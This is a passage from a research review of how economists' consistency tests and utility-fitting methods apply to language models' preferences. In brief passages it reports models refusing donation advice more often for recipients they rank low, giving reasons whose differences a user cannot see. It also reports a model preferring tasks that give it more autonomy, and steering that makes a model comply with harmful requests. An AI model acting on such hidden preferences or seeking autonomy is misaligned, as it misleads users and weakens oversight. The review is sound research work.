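Economists usually test consistency by giving people budgets to spend instead of pairs to compare. Afriat's test for contradictory purchases gives only a pass or a fail, so researchers usually report the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how serious the contradictions are. To compute it, we count a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the buyer spent, and lower $e$ from 1 until the contradictions disappear. The buyer who spent $4 on two coffees when two teas cost $2, and the next day spent $4 on two teas when two coffees cost $2, scores 0.5, while a consistent buyer scores 1.

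Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four sets of 25 tasks. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods, whose prices varied from task to task. Each set used a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set 100 times and gave the same tasks to people. In one variation, they stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". In another, they offered 11 options from each budget. The average scores were as follows.

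| Goods | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prices restated | Eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The last two columns are for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its scores were near-perfect in the standard version, which was not easy to pass, since 99.9 per cent of simulated buyers who chose at random contradicted themselves. But its consistency depended heavily on the format. Its scores fell more than people's did in the other two versions.

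GPT-3.5-Turbo may have scored high because it had learned a simple arithmetic rule, judging by the utility functions that Chen and colleagues estimated. These functions rank bundles by $\alpha x^\rho+(1-\alpha)y^\rho$, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two goods. In all four domains, the model's $\alpha$ was between 0.50 and 0.52 and its $\rho$ between 0.46 and 0.52. It apparently weighed meat against tomatoes just as it weighed its own money against a stranger's, whereas people gave their own money a weight of about 0.74. When $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both exactly 0.5, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. For example, if a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, two-thirds of the points should go on meat. A model that had learned only this rule would score 1 in every domain.

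*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) later applied the same index to moral questions by repeatedly giving models the same survey with different but overlapping sets of possible answers. Andrews cites a 2025 result by Wen that giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced its consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It also notes that these tests treat a prompt as a budget and the generated text as a purchase, although Afriat's theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets.

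Most of these experiments could be more demanding. With only two goods, purchases that never contradict each other in pairs can't form a longer cycle, so the test reveals little about Transitivity. Andrews recommends richer menus, which cost little to run on a language model. He also proposes a test by the economists Echenique and Saito that examines beliefs and utilities together. A model would buy claims at various prices that pay out only if it rains or only if it stays dry, and the test would check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money explain all the purchases. As of August 2026, nobody appears to have run this test on language models. A related study by Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities models state do not fully explain their decisions.

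### Estimating preferences and errors together

Fitting a utility function on the assumption that a model chooses well can make an error look like a preference. Suppose a model contributes little to a shared fund that would repay everyone in later rounds. It may give little weight to the other players' payoffs, or it may have failed to account for later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate both influences together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*.

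Their utility function has four weights:

$$U=\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

$X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ its partner's and $E$ the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_a$ measures altruism and $\theta_{eq}$ measures dislike of inequality. (They also divide the whole by a constant to set the scale.) Five further numbers describe how the model turns utilities into choices. They cover how reliably it picks better actions, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it lapses and chooses at random. The probability of an action is

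$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lapse rate, $\omega$ is the chance of looking only one round ahead, and $n$ is the number of actions. Say a player can contribute 0 to 10 tokens, and would contribute 4 with probability 0.5 when planning fully and 0.1 when looking one round ahead. If $\omega$ is 0.25 and $\epsilon$ is 0.11, the overall probability is 0.89 × 0.4 + 0.01, or about 0.37.

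This separates a reward from a planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot determine how to do so. Abels and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that the planner has only these five kinds of flaw, that it never favours worse actions over better ones except by repetition or accident, and that large errors are unlikely. Their estimates are reliable only to the extent that these assumptions hold.

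The researchers applied the method to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, in which players fund a public good, contribute to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a resource that can run out. They also gave the models 15 tests of preferences outside the games, including budget choices. Ten tests were established, and the researchers designed the other five. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in these tests, but in the games their estimated altruism was close to zero. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the models still earned more for themselves than expected from the tests in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

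The method did better at predicting one game from another. The researchers gave each model prompts that described 23 sets of priorities, fitted its preferences and errors in one game, and predicted its choices in the others. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner that knew the priorities in the prompt. Estimates that allowed for errors predicted held-out behaviour better than those that assumed near-perfect choices. But these results mostly concern how consistently a model follows priorities given in a prompt, and that consistency varied. When the prompt made the environment the only priority, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.423 in the game about a limited resource.

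The researchers caution that when preferences and errors are fitted together, more than one combination can explain the same choices. They also used only one wording for each game and each set of priorities, and the prompt disclosed the partners' strategies. A model that expected its partner to cheat might contribute little even if it cared about the partner's payoff, and this method would classify it as selfish.

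## Do the preferences survive changes in wording, options and intensity?

Most of the good fits in the last section came from asking one kind of question about a fixed list of outcomes. Five studies from 2026 changed the questions in ways that should leave a real preference unchanged or shift it in a known direction. The models usually kept a rough order, still choosing much better options over much worse ones. The strength of their preferences was far less stable, and many models declined to choose when researchers let them.

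### Making an outcome better

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, changing one property, such as the quality of a generator. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders.

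They compared every step with the same 30 statements, asking about each pair ten times in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the steps improve. The share of curves that passed averaged 59.5 per cent across 16 configurations (some models ran both with and without reasoning) and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

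Ajayi and colleagues interpret a falling curve as a failure of Transitivity, reasoning that the model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but B to the improved A. This is correct only if the win rate drops from above a half to below it. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the model still prefers the ladder statement, so there is no cycle.

A model with a real utility function but noisy choices could easily fail such a strict test. Suppose its true win rates rise from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and we estimate each from 20 independent answers. The estimate then has roughly a one-in-five chance of falling at each step, so more than 70 per cent of the estimated curves would fall at least once and fail the test.

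Even the true win rates can fall if some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, which the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues allows. Suppose the comparison statement has a mean utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Step four, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, would beat it 84 per cent of the time. Step five, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, would beat it only 76 per cent of the time, despite its higher mean.

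But random noise can't explain all the failures, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers nearly deterministic. Some of the remaining failures may come from quirks of phrasing, which don't average out when the same question is repeated.

In another respect the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes and a model that ignored the improvements would score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves showed a statistically detectable rise, the lowest share of any configuration. A flat curve can be sensible, since a model should prefer every version of a generator to an asteroid strike. A pretrained-only version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate, 10.1 per cent, although 87.4 per cent of its curves showed a rise. The researchers calculated its win rates from probabilities instead of counting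 answers, so exact ties were presumably rare and even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

The paper's less strict measures better show how serious the failures are. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93.2 per cent of the variation in win rates, and 77.2 per cent of curves showed a detectable rise. The researchers also fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. Given one answer that favoured the ladder statement and one that didn't, the formula ranked them correctly 91.8 per cent of the time. With the steps shuffled, it was still right 66.4 per cent of the time, because it also accounted for how hard each comparison statement was to beat.

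These results suggest a rough utility function with many local errors. They would be hard to explain if the models had no stable ranking, but they give little support for claims about which of two closely ranked outcomes a model prefers.

Larger models did not reliably pass more often. GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher pass rate than the larger standard GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the pass rates of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, and the smallest of the three passed more often with reasoning (58.2 per cent) than the standard model did without it (41.3 per cent). Outside that family, the effect of reasoning was small or negative. Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent, while GLM-4.5's fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

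The ladders themselves may cause some of the failures. Only nine of the 146 candidate ladders clearly passed a check that each step changed just the intended property. The check was inconclusive for another 115, and the researchers kept those that passed the other checks. Pass rates were lowest for personal freedom and religion. The paper links this to disagreement in the training text, but there were only three ladders for personal freedom and one for religion.

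### Changing the order of the options

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. When both options were the same portfolio, most models still strongly favoured one letter. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put almost all the probability on one letter, while Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split.

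This is position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place or label. To remove it, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. If $\Delta u$ is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", the corrected preference for the portfolio that was first listed as A is

$$\Delta z=\tfrac12\left(\Delta u-\Delta u^{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

Suppose the model values one portfolio more than the other by 1 and adds 2 to whichever is labelled A. Option A then leads by 3 when it is the better portfolio and by 1 when it is the worse one. Half the difference between these leads is 1, the part due to the portfolios, and half their sum is 2, the bias towards A.

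The correction works as long as the bias is the same in both presentations of a pair, even if it varies from pair to pair. It did vary between sets of pairs, as Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option on average in one set and the second option in another.

With the correction, the models rarely produced cycles. When Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 85.7 per cent of cases. For other models the figure was as high as 100 per cent, and coin tosses would give 50 per cent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model preferred it. However, transitivity is easier to satisfy here than with the 500 varied outcomes of *Utility Engineering*, because any fixed formula that combines return and risk into one score gives a transitive ranking.

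A user who asks only once gets an answer that hasn't been corrected for position bias. Buchanan and Foster measured how often seven open models picked the same position after the two options were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the portfolios were designed to be equally attractive. Position bias therefore mostly affects close choices. It violates an assumption researchers make before applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that an outcome is the same wherever it appears in the list, but it does not directly violate any of the axioms.

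In moral choices, the order of the options matters more. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two violations of moral values was worse, using seven values such as loyalty and fairness. Each model was tested at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, giving 60 sets of 21 comparisons. In 60 per cent of the sets, the model's favoured options all fitted a single ranking of the values, which would happen by chance in about one set in 400. But only 13 per cent of sets fitted a ranking with the model giving its favoured option at least 90 per cent probability in every pair.

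Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

Averaging can hide such instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the probabilities over both orders and all severities, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these rankings were very similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging over the two orders reasonably corrects for position bias, but also averaging over different questions can produce a ranking that the model never follows.

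Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that cycles arise because a model mixes several consistent rankings, as in the earlier drinks example. If so, a model that picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Only 22 per cent of the sets in the moral study met all constraints of this kind. A mixture may still predict choices better than a single ranking, even if neither fits exactly.

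Position bias also complicates the claim that more capable models are more coherent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that when 20 models chose among questions from Quora, preference cycles were rarer in the more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models with a strong position bias changed the correlation to −0.60. On tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the correlation with such models excluded was only −0.25, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

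### Adding an option that nobody should pick

Under Luce's axiom, adding a third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. The axiom failed in the earlier café example because the new tea was nearly identical to an existing one. Buchanan and Foster ruled out that explanation for a failure by adding a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others. Economists call this a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

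The score is $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, where $D$ is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios, so it is 1 if the log-odds stay the same. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.17.

Such a shift does not always change which option the model favours. Suppose a model picks one portfolio over another 98 per cent of the time. If the extra option divides the odds by 15, the model still favours the same portfolio, 77 per cent of the time. But if it started at 80 per cent, it would drop to 21 per cent and its preference would reverse. The order of preference is therefore robust when the gap is large, but the strength of preference depends on which other options are offered. That is a problem for any conclusion that relies on strength, such as an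 exchange rate between lives in two countries.

The scores are a poor guide to which model is most coherent, because indecisiveness raises a model's score. A model that always chose by coin toss would score 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored best of the 12 models and was also the least decisive. An extra percentage point of return raised its logit by only 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. Buchanan and Foster also trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but different degrees of decisiveness. The score fell from 0.948 for the least decisive copy to 0.496 for the most decisive.

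Even so, the copy that scored 0.948 was far more decisive than the original model, and it split its probability almost evenly between identical portfolios. Its training had penalised both position bias and sensitivity to the extra option. So a decisive model can be much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most of the 12 were, at least in the narrow domain it was trained on.

### Rewording the question

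Buchanan and Foster summarised each open model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. They then repeated the experiment with two other wordings of the prompt, one of them a compact list of the same numbers.

For Gemma 4, $\beta$ stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with the second and 0.00015 with the compact list. Suppose one portfolio returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, and another returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15. Their utilities are 0.9 and 3.6 with the original wording, so the safer portfolio ranks higher, but 9.8 and 6.0 with the compact list, so the riskier one does.

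Llama's choices were at least 97 per cent transitive with every wording. So a model's choices can be transitive under each wording and still not fit a single utility function across all of them. To attribute one utility function to the model, we have to assume that different descriptions of the same portfolio count as the same outcome, and that assumption fails for Llama.

Asking for an explanation before the answer did not fix position bias either. When Buchanan and Foster tried this with four small models, the bias towards the first option grew in three of them, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 on the logit scale in Llama. In the fourth, Qwen 3 8B, the bias switched to the second option. Reasoning did help the GPT-5.4 models on the ladders, but Buchanan and Foster's models were older and smaller.

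### Letting the model decline to choose

None of these experiments can show whether a model's preferences are complete, because they all require the model to choose. Buchanan and Foster report a "completeness" score, but it measures how much probability the model puts on the permitted letters, and so how well it follows the format, whether or not it has a preference. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

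In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) first asked 24 models to choose between pairs of 16 abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness, but also let them answer "equal" or "it depends". The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across models.

The two neutral answers have different implications for Completeness. "Equal" is compatible with the axiom, which allows indifference. "It depends" could indicate a preferential gap, but it could also be the right answer to a question that leaves out relevant details. An agent that can rank every detailed situation might still be unable to say whether privacy matters more than truthfulness in general. Training may also have taught models to avoid taking sides on moral questions. The neutral answers were always listed third and fourth, so position bias could have affected how often models chose them.

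Detailed questions are therefore a better test. The researchers also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions, each supported by some of the values. Some models mostly made definite choices, but the versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. Slightly improving one of the actions, as in Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg, could show whether a model is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap, in which case it could remain neutral after the improvement.

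The neutral answers also affect whether a model's choices match the values it states. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values twice, once from the abstract questions (stated preferences) and once from the dilemmas (revealed preferences). They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
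|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the second row, this removes weak preferences, and the preferences that models state when they could have answered neutrally match their forced choices in dilemmas fairly well. That is evidence of a real but partial order among the values. The low agreement in the third row is harder to interpret. When nearly all answers are neutral, a ranking is based on only a few choices and is weak evidence of the model's values, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that its stated and revealed values conflict.

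Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into the prompt before the dilemmas and told the model to follow it. Agreement between stated rankings and choices fell for many models, including all the Claude models they tested.

### Asking for prices

Prices allow a direct test of preference strength because they put every preference on the same scale. Ford and colleagues, who reported the mismatched hotel prices discussed under money pumps, also tested whether any single utility function could reproduce a model's valuations. The six models valued options for a described user, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. The results therefore concern a model's estimates of someone else's preferences. A model could estimate those badly and still have consistent preferences of its own.

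The researchers asked 300 questions, 15 times each, some about the price of one item and others about the gap between two offers. They divided the questions into nine groups by product and user, and within each group they assigned every item the value that best fit the answers. For five of the six models, no set of values could reproduce the average answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set of values could do so in four of the groups.

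The remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of typical prices for flights and flats, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The size of the error matters more than the statistical rejection, because a large enough sample would reveal even a trivial inconsistency. An error of a few per cent might not matter to someone comparing flights, but the hotel errors are large enough to affect many purchases.

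The two kinds of question implied detectably different gaps in value between the same two offers in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. They implied clearly opposite preferences in only 2 to 12.5 per cent. So here too, changing the kind of question often altered the strength of preference but mostly preserved the order.

Splitting one comparison into smaller ones caused further errors. A model's estimates of how much more a user would pay for each small increase in a flat's size should add up to the price of the whole increase. In four such tests, the average mismatch for GPT-OSS-120B grew from 8 per cent of the price with two steps to 36 per cent with 16. Every other model also had a larger mismatch with 16 steps than with two.

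A consistent person could fail some of these tests too. Ford and colleagues assume that the utility of an offer is the item's value minus its price, so an extra $100 matters equally at any price. For a traveller on a tight budget, it may matter much more when the room costs $900 than when it costs $100. The hotel prices ranged from $100 to $1,000, so this assumption may account for part of the large error for hotels. A utility function that let the importance of money vary might fit better, but Ford and colleagues do not test one.

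People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. Ford and colleagues did not ask people their questions, but they suggest doing so to find out which kind of question better captures what a user wants, and whether the models are any less consistent than the people they would be choosing for.

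## Do the measured preferences guide other behaviour, and do they belong to the model or to a persona?

A utility function fitted to a questionnaire matters for safety only if the preferences it describes also influence what the model does elsewhere. So far, these preferences seem to influence models' decisions more than their effort. Models recommend the outcomes they rank highly, but they don't write better to bring those outcomes about. The preferences also change greatly when a prompt gives the model a different character, so they may belong to a persona rather than to the model as a whole.

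### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

People show how much they value something partly by how hard they work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do the same, using the utility functions that predicted held-out choices so well. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

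For every comparison, a model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked saving 60 people from Kenya near the top and saving one person from Russia near the bottom. A panel of three other models then judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

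Texts written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for them.

We could conclude little from this if the models had already been writing as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't recognise better writing. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran a comparison in which both prompts offered money for a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to make every effort. The texts written with this added urging won 76.8 per cent of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent.

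The models might also have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. To check this, the researchers offered harmful outcomes and compared the results with those from a competition that had no sponsor. With refusals removed, the texts written for harmful outcomes won only 40.5 per cent of the time, so the models could react to what the sponsor would fund.

These controls make the main result much more informative. The top of its confidence interval is only 3.6 percentage points above chance, less than a seventh of the effect of exhortation. The win rate was highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, but it did not rise steadily with the gap. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference, and they wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

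### What the null result leaves open

An expected utility maximiser makes an extra effort if

$$\Delta p\,\Delta U>c$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the effort raises the chance of winning, $\Delta U$ is how much better winning the prize is than not winning it, and $c$ is what the effort costs the agent. Suppose extra effort raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent and costs 0.1. A prize worth 3 justifies the effort, because 0.1 × 3 is 0.3, but a prize worth 0.5 does not.

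If effort had no downside for the agent, it would do its best for either prize, since saving even one person is better than saving nobody. But the models wrote better when urged to, so they can't have been doing their best without urging.

It is harder to rule out that the models didn't believe the offers. It is not very plausible that a sponsor would save 1,000 people from a terminal illness only if an essay won a competition, and a model that treated the offer as fiction would have no reason to try harder. The models' reaction to harmful outcomes counts only partly against this explanation, because developers train models not to assist with harm, and a model might write worse at any hint of it, whether or not it believed the offer. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the task, so a model that followed this instruction might have ignored the offer.

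A model could also believe the offer, prefer the outcome and still write no better, because its training rewarded good writing regardless of who benefits. Similarly, a surgeon who operates with equal care on friends and strangers may still care more about her friends. We could describe the model's behaviour by adding a large term for professional conduct to its utility function, but if we add the term only after seeing the result, we are again fitting a function to whatever the model does.

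Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by pairwise choice do not act as desires that motivate these models, so seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The first claim is well supported for the tasks they tested, though they did not test the most capable models. The second needs more care, because an agent's preferences can lead it to make harmful choices even if they don't affect how hard it tries. For example, an assistant that distributes aid among countries could favour some nationalities even if it would never write a better essay to benefit them.

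### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied whether preferences predict both decisions and effort. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and to rank 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.91 for every model.

In separate conversations, the models advised a user who had to choose between two recipients. The advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. In a later version of the study, Slama and colleagues gave the simulated users priorities that either matched or conflicted with the model's preferences. They report that all five models again gave advice in line with the model's own preferences.

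"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, so the high correlations may show only that models answer similar questions similarly. The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers counted how many attempts it took to get a recommendation. All five models refused more often when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

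The models' reasons for refusing also depended on the recipient. Three of the models called the donation a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals about the highest-ranked recipients. For the lowest-ranked recipients, they did so in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals and appealed to neutrality much more often. A user who saw only one refusal could not detect this difference.

However, these correlations do not show that the preferences caused the refusals. A controversial organisation might both rank low and trigger refusals because models learn to avoid controversy. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data rather than the pursuit of goals.

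The models' measured preferences had little apparent effect on their effort. The models answered reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, but the difference was under one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant effect. The researchers also found no effect on tasks that required tools or hacking skills, though they used only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

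A model's decisions do not always follow its measured preferences. For example, Abels and colleagues observed unexpectedly selfish play in games. The effect on the other player and the environment depended on the game and the model.

### Choosing tasks and helping other agents

Developers also measure which tasks their models choose. *Task Preferences*, a digest of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes pairwise comparisons of 3,600 synthetic tasks. The best predictors of the models' choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks, and it was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

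These choices are closer to action than opinions about asteroids are, especially when the model then has to do the task it picks. But developers train models to prefer helpful and harmless tasks, so that preference is less informative than the preference for autonomy, unless training also rewarded long, open-ended work.

Anthropic runs these tests partly to assess whether its models have interests that matter morally. *Section 5* of the same digest reports that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with internal representations of emotion. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 again in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the results contained few surprises.

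Another test is whether a model will end a conversation when it has the option. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) studies this behaviour, which it calls bailing. Bailing is a different kind of behaviour from answering a questionnaire, so it could provide independent evidence of what a model avoids. That evidence would be even stronger if models gave something up in order to leave.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models in seven settings with other AI agents and measured how often each acted as though it cared about the others' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most. It also showed this kind of sensitivity to what it had to give up, helping more when the sacrifice was smaller and when the other agent expressed more distress. We would expect this pattern if Opus 4.8 valued both its own task and the other agent's welfare and traded one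 off against the other. But Cassel and colleagues caution that they can't easily tell whether concern for the other agent caused the behaviour. A model could have learned from human writing that people help when it is easy.

### Altering the representation of value

Experiments inside the model can test causes more directly. In the steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues gained almost complete control over Gemma's choices between tasks it would actually carry out. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was not.

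When both tasks were harmless, pushing strongly against just one made the model choose the other every time, but pushing in favour of just one made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already valued most ordinary tasks highly, so there was little room to raise their value.

The same direction affected behaviour outside these choices. Steering along it could make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and mention ethical concerns less often. We would expect this if the direction represented how good an option is, but also if it represented the narrower property of willingness to go along with a request. Readings along the direction also separated true statements from false ones, which suggests that it represents more than a preference for certain tasks.

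Gilg and colleagues describe two related results. Lu, Song and Wang found a direction in a Qwen model that controlled its answers about value, sentiment and truth (*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, 2025). Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions influence what the model writes.

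Together, these experiments make it likely that some models contain evaluative representations that help produce their choices. They do not show that every model does, or that any of these representations gives each outcome one stable value. Steering Qwen-3.5-122B along the preference direction did not produce the effect seen in Gemma, although the direction predicted preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma.

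### Simulators and role-players

A model that can imitate many people can also imitate many sets of preferences. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) and *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed this into a general view of language models. As Ajayi and colleagues summarise it, a model learns many possible characters during pretraining and simulates or role-plays particular ones in conversation. On this view, the model is more like a superposition of a vast number of possible characters than a person with opinions.

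We can write a simple version of this idea as

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(a\mid c,x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is an answer and $c$ is a character. Suppose we ask whether to abolish the death penalty. With no character in the prompt, the model gives 95 per cent of the weight to a helpful assistant, who favours abolition 90 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent to others, who favour it 40 per cent of the time. The model then favours abolition 87.5 per cent of the time. If the prompt names a senator who is tough on crime, 90 per cent of the weight may go to a character who favours abolition 5 per cent of the time and the rest to the assistant. The model now favours abolition 13.5 per cent of the time, though none of its parameters have changed.

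The formula is a simplification, since a model need not contain separate characters whose answers it averages. But it shows that training could change a model's apparent preferences either by making a different character more likely or by changing what a character prefers.

Mazeika and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play more than 30 political figures and groups, and plotted the resulting utilities with those of language models answering as themselves. On two axes that captured about 83 per cent of the variation, the simulated figures spread out from left to right, but most of the models answering as themselves fell in one small region. A single model playing different political roles therefore produced much more varied preferences than models from several companies did by default.

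A good fit under one prompt can't show that the utility function belongs to the model's parameters, because the same parameters produce choices that fit contradictory functions under other prompts. This holds even if the model imitates the politicians inaccurately. But the simulated politicians don't prove that the model has no preferences of its own, since an actor who plays heroes and villains still has preferences.

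### A default character

Users mostly meet one character, the Assistant. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training refines this character and makes it the one the model usually plays. Developers do this deliberately. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes work on an ideal assistant persona, and *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values that Anthropic wants this character to have and uses in its training.

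Some evidence suggests that the default persona is stable. Ajayi and colleagues cite several studies which found that personas correspond to stable internal representations. One of these, *The assistant axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, studies how to locate and stabilise the default persona. Slama and colleagues cite a study by Lee, Lee and Cho in which models' values changed little under a wide range of persona prompts.

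That last finding seems to conflict with the results for the simulated politicians. This may be because a prompt naming a famous politician specifies policy views in detail, while a description of an ordinary person leaves more for the default character to fill in. Stability may also depend on conversation length. Gilg and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that internal representations of properties such as factuality can change over a conversation to fit the role the model is playing.

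Developers train their models to act as similar helpful assistants, which could partly explain why models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable. Comparing models' utilities before and after this training would help separate its effect from that of overlapping pretraining data.

### Do personas share a representation of value?

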